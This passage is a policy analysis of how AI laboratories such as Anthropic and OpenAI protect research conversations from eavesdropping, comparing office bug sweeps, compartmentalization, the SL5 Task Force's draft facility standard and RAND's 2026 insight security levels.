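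Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding" and said that many of the listed measures were already in place. It did not say which ones, so the sweeps may have started before October 2024. It also gave no schedule and did not name the offices or the people who would search them. The ASL-3 security section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions only "physical security", alongside encryption and cloud security.

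Other items on the list also affect how much an eavesdropper could learn. Anthropic planned to give staff different clearance levels, with separate permissions for each role, and to restrict information such as training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). It also planned to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers and to supply approved accessories. That would make it harder to slip a bugged device into a delivery, as happened with the typewriters sent to the American embassy in Moscow.

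Many people first heard of the sweeps in March 2025, when CNBC presented them as new. Slashdot's *Anthropic Will Begin Sweeping Offices For Hidden Devices* reproduces part of that story. A later version, carried by NBC Miami, correctly dates the plan to October 2024. Anthropic updated its policy on 31 March 2025, but its announcement covered the capabilities that would trigger stronger protections and did not repeat the plan for sweeps. CNBC also reported that Anthropic had confirmed setting up an executive risk council and an in-house security team, both promised in October, but this confirmation did not cover the sweeps.

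Anthropic put the ASL-3 standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the security half of the standard concerns stolen weights. That month the company also narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders; it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger of someone misusing it to make weapons. That argument about weights does not apply to a training method, which a single employee could give to a rival.

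### What remains in Anthropic's current documents

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and does not mention sweeps. It no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because the company found such lists "overly rigid". Anthropic now describes its existing protections in periodic Risk Reports.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists physical attacks as one of six ways someone might try to steal model weights. None of the ten notable controls it lists concerns offices or conversations, but several would make eavesdropping harder. For example, employees' devices run only approved software, which can block malware that would switch on a laptop's microphone.

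The first control on the list limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which slows the theft of weights but does not protect speech. An hour of compressed speech takes up about 11 megabytes, so more than 90,000 hours of recorded meetings would fit in the space of one terabyte of weights. A recorder in someone's pocket would not use the company's network.

Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the new report contained the same ten controls, with caveats on six of them redacted. Both reports put state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of ASL-3. In August the company added that no leading AI developer could yet stop such attackers.

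Anthropic may well still sweep its offices for microphones. Its Risk Reports concentrate on catastrophic risks, and a company has good reason to keep the timing of such searches secret. But outsiders cannot check whether the sweeps continue. Under the current policy, Anthropic must either keep following the practices it describes in a Risk Report or disclose important changes. If a Risk Report never described the sweeps, the company could stop them without telling anyone.

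The policy also recommends protecting model weights from theft at a level roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop a standard state operation, once models can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks its models could do this as early as the beginning of 2027. The recommendation is for the industry as a whole, and the company says it cannot promise to follow it alone.

### Anthropic's experiment with a secure research environment

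In February 2026 Anthropic listed several ambitious security projects it might undertake, including identifying its most valuable "algorithmic IP" (techniques it owns) and finding ways to give it extra protection, and continuously vetting people in high-risk jobs. By April it had chosen two other projects, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of security and safety targets. One was a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical protection to match. The other was a method of proving which model had produced a given output.

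In May the company postponed the first stage of the prototype from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype and had begun introducing some of the controls it had identified. Most of the work had gone into measuring how much the isolated systems would slow researchers down. The project "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work". The company also added physical security at data centres, which hold the weights, to its goals for July 2027 because it was building more of its own. Researchers, however, mostly talk in offices.

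This update came six days after the complaint about the recorder at OpenAI became public. Most of the work it describes must have been done earlier, so it is not evidence of how Anthropic responded to the case. It does show that Anthropic was willing to test extreme security on its computers but had put off the physical part.

### Projects that OpenAI staff could not discuss freely

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's measures comes from a *Financial Times* article of July 2025. The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) points out. Many other outlets repeated the article's claims without independently confirming them.

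According to these accounts, OpenAI had installed fingerprint readers to control access to its offices and tightened its vetting of staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that the company kept internal systems offline unless someone approved an internet connection. OpenAI had also adopted "information tenting", under which employees could work on a sensitive project only if the company had admitted them.

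OpenAI has restricted conversation as well as access to files. While developing its first reasoning model, o1, under the code name Strawberry, it told staff not to discuss the project in open office areas unless they were sure the colleagues around them were authorised, according to Design & Reuse. One employee complained that "you either had everything or nothing". City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

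OpenAI was restricting talk about o1 before it released the model in September 2024, months before DeepSeek released R1. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI sped up its security work after R1 appeared because it suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. Restricting conversations would not have prevented such copying, which requires only an account.

The reported measures did not keep a recorder out of OpenAI's executive conference room in September 2026. Either the room had no fingerprint reader, or the reader did not stop whoever hid the device. The engineer charged in the case had allegedly looked up meeting rooms and their calendars. A company that restricts access to a project should therefore also restrict who can see where and when the project team meets.

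### Limiting the listeners and protecting the room

OpenAI's rule about Strawberry limited who could take part in a conversation, while a soundproof room limits who can overhear it from outside. Either measure protects against a curious colleague at the next desk. However, a team member recruited as a spy can still attend meetings in a soundproof room, and a hidden microphone can pick up what the team says even when only authorised staff take part.

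The two measures also depend on each other, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each person who knows a method has a 0.1 percent chance of passing it to a rival in a given year, and that there is a 5 percent chance that someone bugs the team's meeting room and learns the method. If *n* people know the method, the chance that it leaks in a year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n \times (1 - 0.05)$$

For a perfectly protected room, the last factor becomes 1.

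| | 500 people know the method | 50 people know it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room | 42% | 10% |
| Perfectly protected room | 39% | 5% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds whenever many people know a secret. Protecting the room hardly helps while 500 people can leak the method. Once only 50 know it, the microphone accounts for about half of the remaining risk. A laboratory should therefore usually first limit who has access to its most valuable projects, then consider protecting the rooms where those teams meet.

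A team that cannot discuss a restricted project freely in the open office will hold more of its discussions in a few closed rooms. A spy then has fewer places to bug but hears more in each. The company can afford better doors, locks and searches because it has fewer rooms to protect.

Unlike soundproofing, compartmentalization can prevent colleagues from helping each other. Someone outside a project may know why an experiment failed, but cannot help if nobody may describe it to them. At a company that competes on the speed of its research, managers will be tempted to admit more people. Anthropic has recently moved the other way. Until July 2026, it had to share its complete Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Since then, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees. It explained that some of the information might need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially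 as the company grew.

### What sweeps and access rules would catch

Regular sweeps are most useful against a device that stays in place for a long time. If a visitor leaves a transmitter in a meeting room and each monthly sweep has a 50 percent chance of finding it, the transmitter has less than a 2 percent chance of going undetected through six sweeps.

A recorder that stays for only a few days is much harder to catch. The one at OpenAI had been in the room for about two days when staff found it. A monthly sweep would have had roughly a one in fifteen chance of falling within those two days and, at the same 50 percent detection rate, a one in thirty chance of finding the device. Anthropic's plan to adapt sweeps to particular events could improve those odds if it means searching a room just before an important meeting.

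The calculation for the transmitter assumes that each sweep is a fresh chance to find it. That is wrong if the device is switched off whenever searchers are in the building, because a search for radio signals will miss it every time. Searchers would have to take furniture and fittings apart or use equipment that detects electronic components even without power. Such equipment is slow to use in a room full of screens and cables, which contain the same kinds of components. It also helps to keep the date of a sweep secret from most staff, including the people who manage room bookings.

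A fingerprint reader can stop an outsider with a stolen badge, and its records can help investigators work out who entered a room. It does not stop an authorised person from bringing in a recorder.

Anthropic also plans to create central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027 and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. These records could reveal an engineer who copies files, as Linwei Ding did at Google. They would not include a spoken explanation unless the company also recorded and transcribed its meetings. Transcripts would create a new risk, because a hacker could search months of conversations without planting a microphone.

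Sweeps and fingerprint readers do not protect conversations outside the office. Researchers discuss work in restaurants, at conferences and on video calls from home, where a company cannot easily search for microphones or check who is in the next room. Rules about who may hear a project discussed can still apply there, but they rely on the speaker to notice who is listening. A researcher who can recognise an unauthorised colleague in the office cannot know who is sitting at the next table in a café.

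## Proposals for secure research offices, from 2024 to the SL5 draft standard

A laboratory can give its researchers a secure office and tell them to keep sensitive talk inside it, since it cannot search every café for microphones. Several authors have proposed such offices or buildings since 2024, but for different purposes, and some were hardly concerned with speech.

### Protecting methods before weights

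In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought laboratories might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as early as 2027. He argued that the methods behind it needed protection from foreign states years before the weights did.

He argued that stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 would not have helped China much, because better models would soon replace that model. But he believed that laboratories were already inventing the methods that would lead to AGI, including new uses of reinforcement learning, and that someone who stole these methods in 2024 could still use them years later.

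Aschenbrenner also estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to about a third each year. He guessed that American chip export controls had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs by a similar factor. On those figures, leaking one year's worth of new methods would offset the controls.

He complained that a spy could pick up secrets at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He proposed, among other remedies, that all research staff work in a SCIF, but he did not estimate the cost or explain how such an office would work. He thought that only the government could provide this level of security, partly because private companies cannot vet employees as thoroughly or threaten them with prison for leaks.

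Elsewhere in the essay he suggested a more modest approach. Thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, but he thought probably only dozens at any one laboratory needed the details of a particular breakthrough. A company could vet and monitor that group closely, and would need only a few protected rooms.

### Reading rooms for outside auditors

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed secure rooms in 2024 so that outside auditors could examine a model's weights without taking them away. A model from the French company Mistral had leaked that January, reportedly after the company shared it with business partners. Meta's LLaMA had leaked earlier, a week after Meta announced it. A laboratory could guard against leaks by limiting auditors to sending a model questions and reading its answers. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish thought this too restrictive,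 because auditors can hardly study how a model works if they cannot examine its internals.

They suggested a room like a SCIF, where auditors would hand over their phones at the door, work with full access inside and leave without any files. Guards would protect the room, and staff would regularly check for devices left behind. A cheaper option was a locked-down laptop with a screen and keyboard but no ports for copying data.

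These measures are suitable for protecting model weights, but an auditor who learns a training method in the room can repeat it outside. Soundproofing would still make the auditors' discussions with the laboratory's staff harder to overhear.

Volkov and colleagues believed that such rooms could easily be worth their cost in cities and universities with many AI researchers, but left the calculation for later. They did not know whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. Researchers would have to put up with the inconvenience every day, not just for the fortnight that an auditor might accept.

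### Buildings for a state AI project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) considers how the US government could secure a project to build AI far more capable than people. It addresses eavesdropping more directly than the earlier proposals. Harris and Harris, of the advisory firm Gladstone AI, warn that a five-minute conversation could give away a secret worth billions of dollars. They add that a foreign intelligence service could listen to a city office with remote microphones and pass off the operation as ordinary business. They therefore want research, including work on algorithms, to move to new buildings far from dense cities.

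This advice came from former special operations and intelligence staff, who know what the equipment can do. But in their discussion of eavesdropping, Harris and Harris cite no case of anyone using that equipment against an AI laboratory. Distance would also help only against listeners outside the building, so it would not have hindered the recorder at OpenAI.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) also discusses a state project. The SCIF-like buildings it describes are data centres meant to protect model weights. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on weights, told the magazine that putting a whole organisation in a SCIF was "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". He explained that most staff don't need direct access to the full weights of the most advanced model.

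Nevo's plan, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), lists eavesdropping among the threats, but its measures for secure facilities all concern data centres, from a feasibility study to government-owned sites costing tens of billions of dollars. It mentions algorithmic insights only in relation to access controls for computer systems.

Nevo's reassurance is convincing for weights, which few people need to read or copy, but less so for insights, because researchers have to know a method to develop it. If a company extended SL5 to its methods, it would have to put many more people in secure rooms or first reduce the number who know each method.

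### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The most detailed proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit industry group that Thiergart helps lead. About 100 people contribute to its technical work, including security engineers from the leading laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) explains that the group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A laboratory that had prepared could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

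The group published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. This version focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and secure chips. The group updated the online edition on 4 June but kept the version number and the acoustic requirement. Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres with AI laboratories, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile from the research training programme MATS.

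The draft divides a company's premises into red and black zones. Red zones are hardened spaces built to ICD 705 and its companion standard, and any computer that can reach protected information over a network must be inside one. Black zones have no network connection to that information, though they may be in the same building.

Researchers who use the protected network from their desks would therefore have to work in a red zone. A company may have red zones at several sites, with encrypted links between buildings. It could keep a secure office in a city such as San Francisco and run its models in a distant data centre, so researchers wouldn't have to move to the remote sites that Harris and Harris recommend.

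Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or a site security manager accredits the rooms. This avoids the rule that a laboratory needs a government sponsor, but the person approving an office would work for the company that wants to use it. The task force itself asks whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government should treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision.

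The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level, SenL-5, which is for custodians of the model weights, may enter a red zone without an escort. Everyone else, including staff at the second-highest level, needs a SenL-5 escort, and the company must log what they do. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

This rule would make it much harder for an employee to slip into an empty meeting room and hide a recorder. It would also be very awkward in a research office, because everyone on a team of 50 would need either the vetting meant for people who control the weights or a constant escort. The draft makes no exception for researchers.

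### What the draft requires about speech

The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* applies only a subset of ICD 705. Which subset depends on the threats a company prioritizes. A company may be concerned only with the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also with sabotage, AI systems acting on their own and the theft of algorithmic secrets. The task force does not list which rules apply in each case.

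A company concerned only with weights mainly needs to protect server rooms, where a microphone would record mostly fan noise. To protect its methods as well, it would have to consider the offices and meeting rooms where people explain them. The draft does not specify which additional rules those rooms need.

The facility section has just one sentence on acoustic protection. It requires red zones to meet Sound Group 3 or 4, which the task force says prevents eavesdropping through the walls, floor and ceiling. That overstates the protection, because those levels guard only against accidental overhearing. The draft also does not explain when a room needs the higher level, although the US rules require that level for video calls.

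Some of the other rules would also hinder an eavesdropper:

| Rule in the draft | Effect on eavesdropping | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No windows, or sealed and shielded ones where safety codes require them | Makes it harder to watch or listen from outside | Black-zone offices may have ordinary windows |
| No wireless devices | Keeps out phones and smartwatches | A simple recorder has no radio |
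| Double-door entry with identity checks | Stops people from following a colleague in | Nobody has to search bags or pockets |
| Motion sensors, with a response to alarms in 5 or 15 minutes | Makes it risky to plant a device at night | A device can still come in during the day |

The facility section does not mention bug sweeps either. The subset of ICD 705 that a company chooses might require them, but the draft leaves this unclear.

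The definition of a red zone leaves a larger gap because it depends on computer networks. A meeting room with a whiteboard and no computer could count as a black zone, even if a team used it to discuss its most valuable training method. ICD 705 limits secret discussions to accredited rooms. The SL5 Task Force replaces "classified information" with its own category, which covers both models and secrets, so the same restriction could apply to research discussions, but the facility section doesn't include it. The task force could close this gap by adding one sentence that limits discussion of protected methods to red zones.

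Appendix A lists five open questions about physical security, covering radio emissions, power and cooling systems shared between sites, the shielding of server racks, the isolation of weights, and private accreditation. None concerns speech, and the "attenuation" mentioned in one of them means weakening radio signals from the racks. A company that wants to plan rooms for research discussions will also need other guidance, such as the insight security levels that RAND published in 2026.

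### Would secure offices slow research too much?

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that a 10 percent slowdown could hurt a single laboratory competing with others. He argues that if every American laboratory accepted the same slowdown, the country would advance at 90 percent of its former speed but keep its lead, which it would lose to theft without better security.

The 10 percent slowdown that Aschenbrenner uses as an example would mean losing about five weeks of progress a year. The trade is worthwhile if security sets foreign rivals back by more than five weeks a year. He makes it look more favorable by assuming that rivals would steal everything without the new measures and nothing with them. In practice, they also hire researchers, read papers and make their own discoveries. Nobody has measured how much a secure office would slow an AI research team.

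Nevo and the task force avoid part of the objection by asking laboratories only to prepare. Developing secure chips or designing a building does not slow today's research, and a company can wait to use them until the danger justifies doing so. This approach works for protecting model weights, since a company can train its next model inside the new data centre.

It suits conversations less well, because a foreign intelligence service might already have spent years recording researchers in their old offices by the time they moved into secure ones. If Aschenbrenner is right that methods need protection before weights do, the laboratories would have to start with the rooms they already use rather than wait for SL5 buildings.

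### Hiring and vetting

Some engineers would refuse to work under these conditions. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than live in rural North Dakota. Thiergart agrees that almost none want to move to the desert, which may explain why the draft allows several sites.

Harris and Harris reply that many AI researchers regard their work as a calling. They suspect that many of the best would put up with isolation and surveillance to avoid being left behind. That may be true of some, but intelligence agencies worry about keeping even people who chose secret work. *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023), from INSA, an association for the intelligence profession, recommends changes to improve retention and work-life balance.

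Vetting could shrink the hiring pool further. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and notes that a standard government background check can take months or years. Harris and Harris want faster clearances and a larger version of a programme that lets US national laboratories employ foreign scientists. Thiergart also thinks government clearances are too slow and that companies cannot replace their foreign staff. She wants to accept anyone who can pass new checks designed for the industry.

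The draft has companies do this vetting themselves. Employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the company checks it against sources that a private business may lawfully use. It repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on the job. The task force concedes that such vetting has limits and that companies may need government help. It has yet to decide how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard or how much monitoring California's privacy laws allow, and a secure office in San Francisco would face both problems.

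### Keeping discussion open

Thiergart warns that the extreme compartmentalization common in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Aschenbrenner offers quantitative trading firms as a counterexample. People in that industry told him they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their secrets and stay profitable. But those firms mainly guard against competitors, not intelligence services. Many can also use non-compete agreements, which laboratories in California generally cannot.

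He also points to the physicists of 1939 and 1940. Leo Szilard asked them to stop publishing results on nuclear fission that could help Nazi Germany, and most refused before eventually agreeing. The leading AI laboratories have already stopped publishing much of their work. Secure offices would also restrict where researchers may talk and who may join them.

Unlike a rule of silence, a secure office lets everyone allowed inside speak freely. But conversations become harder with people who are not allowed in, such as a colleague from another team or someone working from home.

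## RAND's 2026 report on protecting algorithmic insights

The SL5 Task Force's draft has one sentence on acoustic protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which RAND published on 20 July 2026, gives conversations more attention and is the most direct published answer to when a laboratory needs a protected room. It places acoustically isolated rooms at ISL4, the level meant to stop a standard operation by a leading state. Under this framework, a laboratory can do without such rooms if it wants to stop only criminals and insiders, but if it expects a state to target it, it needs them along with the 38 other measures that ISL4 adds.

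### Twenty experts and a yes-or-no vote

The levels rest largely on expert judgement. In May 2025 the researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco, which ten experts attended in person, and ten more contributed in their own time. The researchers had sent participants worksheets two weeks beforehand, with questions about how feasible each attack route was and how well various security measures would work. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each to hear the reasoning behind such judgements. They later asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to comment on the draft framework.

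For each route, the experts answered yes-or-no questions about whether attackers could use it and whether defenders could limit it. The researchers combined the answers into attack and defence scores from 1 to 5, then compared the two to find levels that were too weak or too strong. If a route scored 4 for attack and only 2 for defence, for example, the level probably needed more protection.

A score built from yes-or-no answers shows how many experts think an attack could work. If 16 of 20 experts think an OC4 team could bug a meeting room, that route gets a high score, but this doesn't mean the team has an 80 percent chance of success. A specialist's answer also counts the same as a guess.

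Few of the participants specialised in anything close to microphones. Four specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in hardware security and three in human intelligence (spying through people). Only one specialised in radio and other wireless attacks, and only one in AI research. Some participants had more than one speciality, but the list has no heading for acoustics, physical security or bug sweeps. The group was therefore better placed to judge how spies steal secrets than how much someone could learn by overhearing a research meeting.

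Readers can't check the ratings. The chapter on attack routes refers them to Appendix D for the full scores, but the published Appendix D is about compartmentalization. The scores aren't in the other chapters or appendices, or on the web page where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues summarise their findings. The report describes the ratings only in words. It names several routes that experts thought even an amateur could use, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, but none of them is a form of listening.

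### Why listening matters more for insights than for weights

The catalogue contains 44 attack routes in nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took most of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights and marked six as new. Four of the six involve watching, listening or talking: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through seemingly innocent conversation. The other two are former employees and training data poisoned so that a model later leaks sensitive information.

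In the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat audio and visual surveillance as high-priority routes for stealing algorithmic insights, because an overheard explanation may be all a thief needs. RAND's 2024 report on weights had described eavesdropping as either a complete attack or one part of a larger one. A tap on a network cable might capture the weights themselves, but a hidden microphone could at most pick up something useful for the next step, such as a password or material for blackmail.

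Weights are also easier to keep in one place than algorithmic insights. Under RAND's 2024 benchmark, weights stay on servers and off laptops from SL2 upwards, which removes whole groups of attacks. A company can't do this with an idea that researchers need for their work, because they take it with them to meetings, on trips and home.

The category that includes eavesdropping grew from three routes in 2024 to nine in 2026. Several of the nine are different ways of overhearing the same meeting:

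| Route | Example cited in the 2026 report | Would soundproofing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Listening from outside the building | A directional microphone advertised with a range of 150 metres | Yes, particularly in a room without windows |
| Recovering sound from vibrating objects | A 2014 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which recovered speech from high-speed video of objects such as a crisp packet | Only if it also keeps outsiders from seeing in |
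| A device hidden inside | The Great Seal in Moscow and the cabinet room in Dili | No, if the device is in the room |
| Equipment that is already there | Flaws found by 2018 in touch panels common in hotels and conference rooms | No |

These examples show that the techniques exist or could work. None involves a technology company's research, and both proven or alleged uses of hidden devices targeted governments. OpenAI's staff found the recorder in their conference room ten weeks after the report came out, too late for the experts to consider it.

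Elicitation needs no listening device. A friendly question at a conference dinner can draw out the same explanation a microphone would record, and the person asking can follow up on anything unclear. The researchers think AI staff are particularly vulnerable to elicitation because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

### The 2024 estimates for eavesdropping

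Without the 2026 scores, the best published figures are in the 2024 report. In it, RAND estimated how likely a single operation by each tier of attacker is to succeed by each route. The scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 percent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 percent, in steps of 20 percentage points.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
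| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The chance that eavesdropping succeeds rises most between OC3, which includes crime syndicates, and OC4, a leading state's standard operation, from 20–40 percent to 60–80 percent. On these figures, a state is about as likely to succeed by listening as by bribery, but a criminal group or insider is much more likely to succeed by bribery.

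Each score refers to a single operation, so the risk grows with the number of attempts. If two intelligence services each made one independent attempt with a 60 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 84 percent.

The estimate is an imperfect guide to the risk of a bugged research meeting. The imagined target was an average technology company with basic security, so the chances should be lower at a laboratory that controls its meeting rooms well. The route also includes tapped telephone lines and network cables, which an acoustic room would not protect. Finally, RAND counted any step towards stealing the weights as a success, such as overhearing a useful password, whereas a listener seeking a training method would have to recognise and understand it.

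The scores reflect whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk of an operation. A 4 for OC4 therefore means that a state has the equipment and that the experts thought the state would probably be willing to use it when necessary to steal a leading model.

The eavesdropping scores of 4 and 5 matter most for deciding whether to build a protected room, but they are among the less certain scores in the report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers. Each published score is a rounded judgement of where their opinions centred. The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on the category that includes eavesdropping. They also agreed less about states than about weaker attackers.

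Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concluded that anyone who relied only on detected operations would underestimate advanced attacks. Outsiders cannot test the experts' claim, but it is consistent with the case of the Moscow microphones, which came to light through defectors.

### What each level requires for speech

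Restrictions on speech begin at ISL2, where managers limit sensitive results, design documents and technical discussions to colleagues who need them for their work. Staff also receive training on how outsiders might try to obtain secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at this level, which requires no changes to rooms.

ISL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. At this level, the company checks who could see into its research areas from the street, a neighbouring building or a shared corridor, then blocks the view with blinds, film or partitions. Staff also have to clear their desks and may not leave sensitive notes on whiteboards. These rules protect what researchers write down during a conversation, but ISL3 adds no protection against someone overhearing it.

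At ISL3, the company also divides its research into formal compartments and gives each a codeword that does not describe its contents. One of the report's invented codewords is "ALPINE", and a stranger who overhears that ALPINE has a problem learns very little from the name.

The lack of acoustic measures at ISL3 is a little surprising. In 2024, RAND placed defences against an attack route at the first security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for that route. Eavesdropping scored 2 for OC3, so some defences should appear at level 3. The 2026 framework carries over RAND's measures for weights, which may cover part of the problem. The experts may also have given eavesdropping a lower score for OC3 in 2025, but the ratings are unpublished, so nobody outside the project can tell.

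If an employee hid the recorder at OpenAI, that was an insider attack, which belongs at OC3 unless a state supplied substantial help. ISL3 adds background screening for new staff and random checks on how employees handle sensitive material. Either might expose or deter a spy, but neither involves searching conference rooms for hidden devices. The rules on unauthorised devices come in at ISL4, although a laboratory could adopt them sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that their levels are meant as a rough guide, not a compliance checklist.

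At ISL4, staff may discuss "extremely sensitive" insights only in dedicated, soundproofed, isolated rooms. The company also adds masking to the external windows of buildings where people work on sensitive insights. According to RAND's 2024 report, a few dollars' worth of materials is now enough to build a simple laser microphone, which can recover speech from the vibrations of a window pane. RAND also cites Soviet equipment that by 1947 could pick up conversations from as far as 1,600 feet away.

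Other measures at ISL4 protect conversations too, even though the report lists them under different headings:

- Personal phones, laptops and wearables stay outside secure research areas, and staff physically screen people to enforce the ban.
- Employees and visitors may have their bags and clothing searched when they leave.
- Fingerprint readers or similar equipment record who enters the most sensitive areas.
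- Sensors look for hidden radio transmitters, and the company scans its networks for unauthorised cameras and smart speakers.
- Metal shielding can block radio signals from secure meeting rooms.

The radio sensors and the network scan would not detect a recorder that never transmits, but the entry and exit searches could still find it. The report's new measures do not include regular bug sweeps, which Anthropic planned in 2024.

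Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say how much sound the ISL4 room must block, who should test it or what makes an insight "extremely sensitive". A company would have to get those details elsewhere, for example from the sound ratings in the American SCIF specification.

ISL5 is meant to protect against top-priority operations by the most capable states. At this level, buildings that house the most valuable insights must meet Intelligence Community Standard 705-1, which sets the physical and technical requirements for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Staff may discuss protected insights only in approved areas, a rule that explicitly covers personal conversations. The facilities section of the SL5 Task Force's draft has no such rule.

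The ban on outside conversations would probably prevent more eavesdropping than thicker walls, because it covers restaurants, conferences and homes. It is also much harder to enforce, since a company can test a wall but mostly has to trust its researchers not to discuss work over dinner. ISL5 therefore prohibits remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and may require some staff to live at or near the site.

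Even ISL5 does not clearly require embassy-grade protection. The report does not mention the stricter American rules for rooms abroad, so a laboratory in California could reasonably read ISL5 as requiring only a domestic SCIF.

### One room among dozens of measures

The soundproof room is a small part of what each level requires. The following counts cover only measures that are new or substantially changed for insights. A laboratory must also keep the measures from all lower levels and adopt RAND's protections for weights at the same level.

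| Type of measure | ISL3 | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to systems and secrets | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Networks and devices | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Handling of data and documents | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Compartmentalization | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Software and suppliers | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Monitoring and detection | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Staff | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Buildings and rooms | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 39 | 10 |

Only two of the 39 additions at ISL4, the isolated rooms and the masked windows, deal directly with the sound of people talking. Another uses noise to hide sounds and signals that equipment gives off. The rest range from separate encryption keys for each compartment to hardware that the company replaces on a fixed schedule.

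The soundproof room is also one of the less intrusive measures at its security level. A researcher might use it for an hour a day, but other measures at that level would also affect life outside the office. A security team monitors building-entry records, travel and the content of communications for staff who handle critical insights. Employees with access to the most sensitive work must disclose relationships that someone could exploit and get permission for international travel. The company also reviews papers and posts that might touch on secret work.

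ISL5 adds fewer measures, but some would change the whole organisation. Staff in the most sensitive compartments are not allowed to work in any other, and access may be limited to people with security clearances from a single country. This limit would exclude many of the foreign researchers American laboratories depend on.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle for protecting insights. They illustrate it with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computation. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the team's leader sends her only a summary of what she needs to know. At ISL3, a cleared researcher writes the summary and sends it through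 a logged channel. By ISL5, she does not know who works on the recipe, and two researchers and a security officer handle her request.

The example concerns hackers and insiders, but the same restrictions would limit what a microphone could collect. A microphone in the data team's meeting room would pick up discussion of the summary but not the recipe, because nobody present would know it.

The example deals with messages and documents, but Dr. Chen could also have asked her question over lunch, where encryption and access lists would not have stopped a helpful colleague from answering. For spoken secrets, compartments depend on people knowing which colleagues they may talk to and following that rule. The report addresses this with training and with confidentiality agreements for each compartment.

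### Where the experts disagreed

Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether acoustic protection is worth having. Some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, including acoustic dampening and shielded facilities, were necessary or worth their cost. Those with backgrounds in the intelligence community mostly considered these measures essential for defending against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say how many people held each view.

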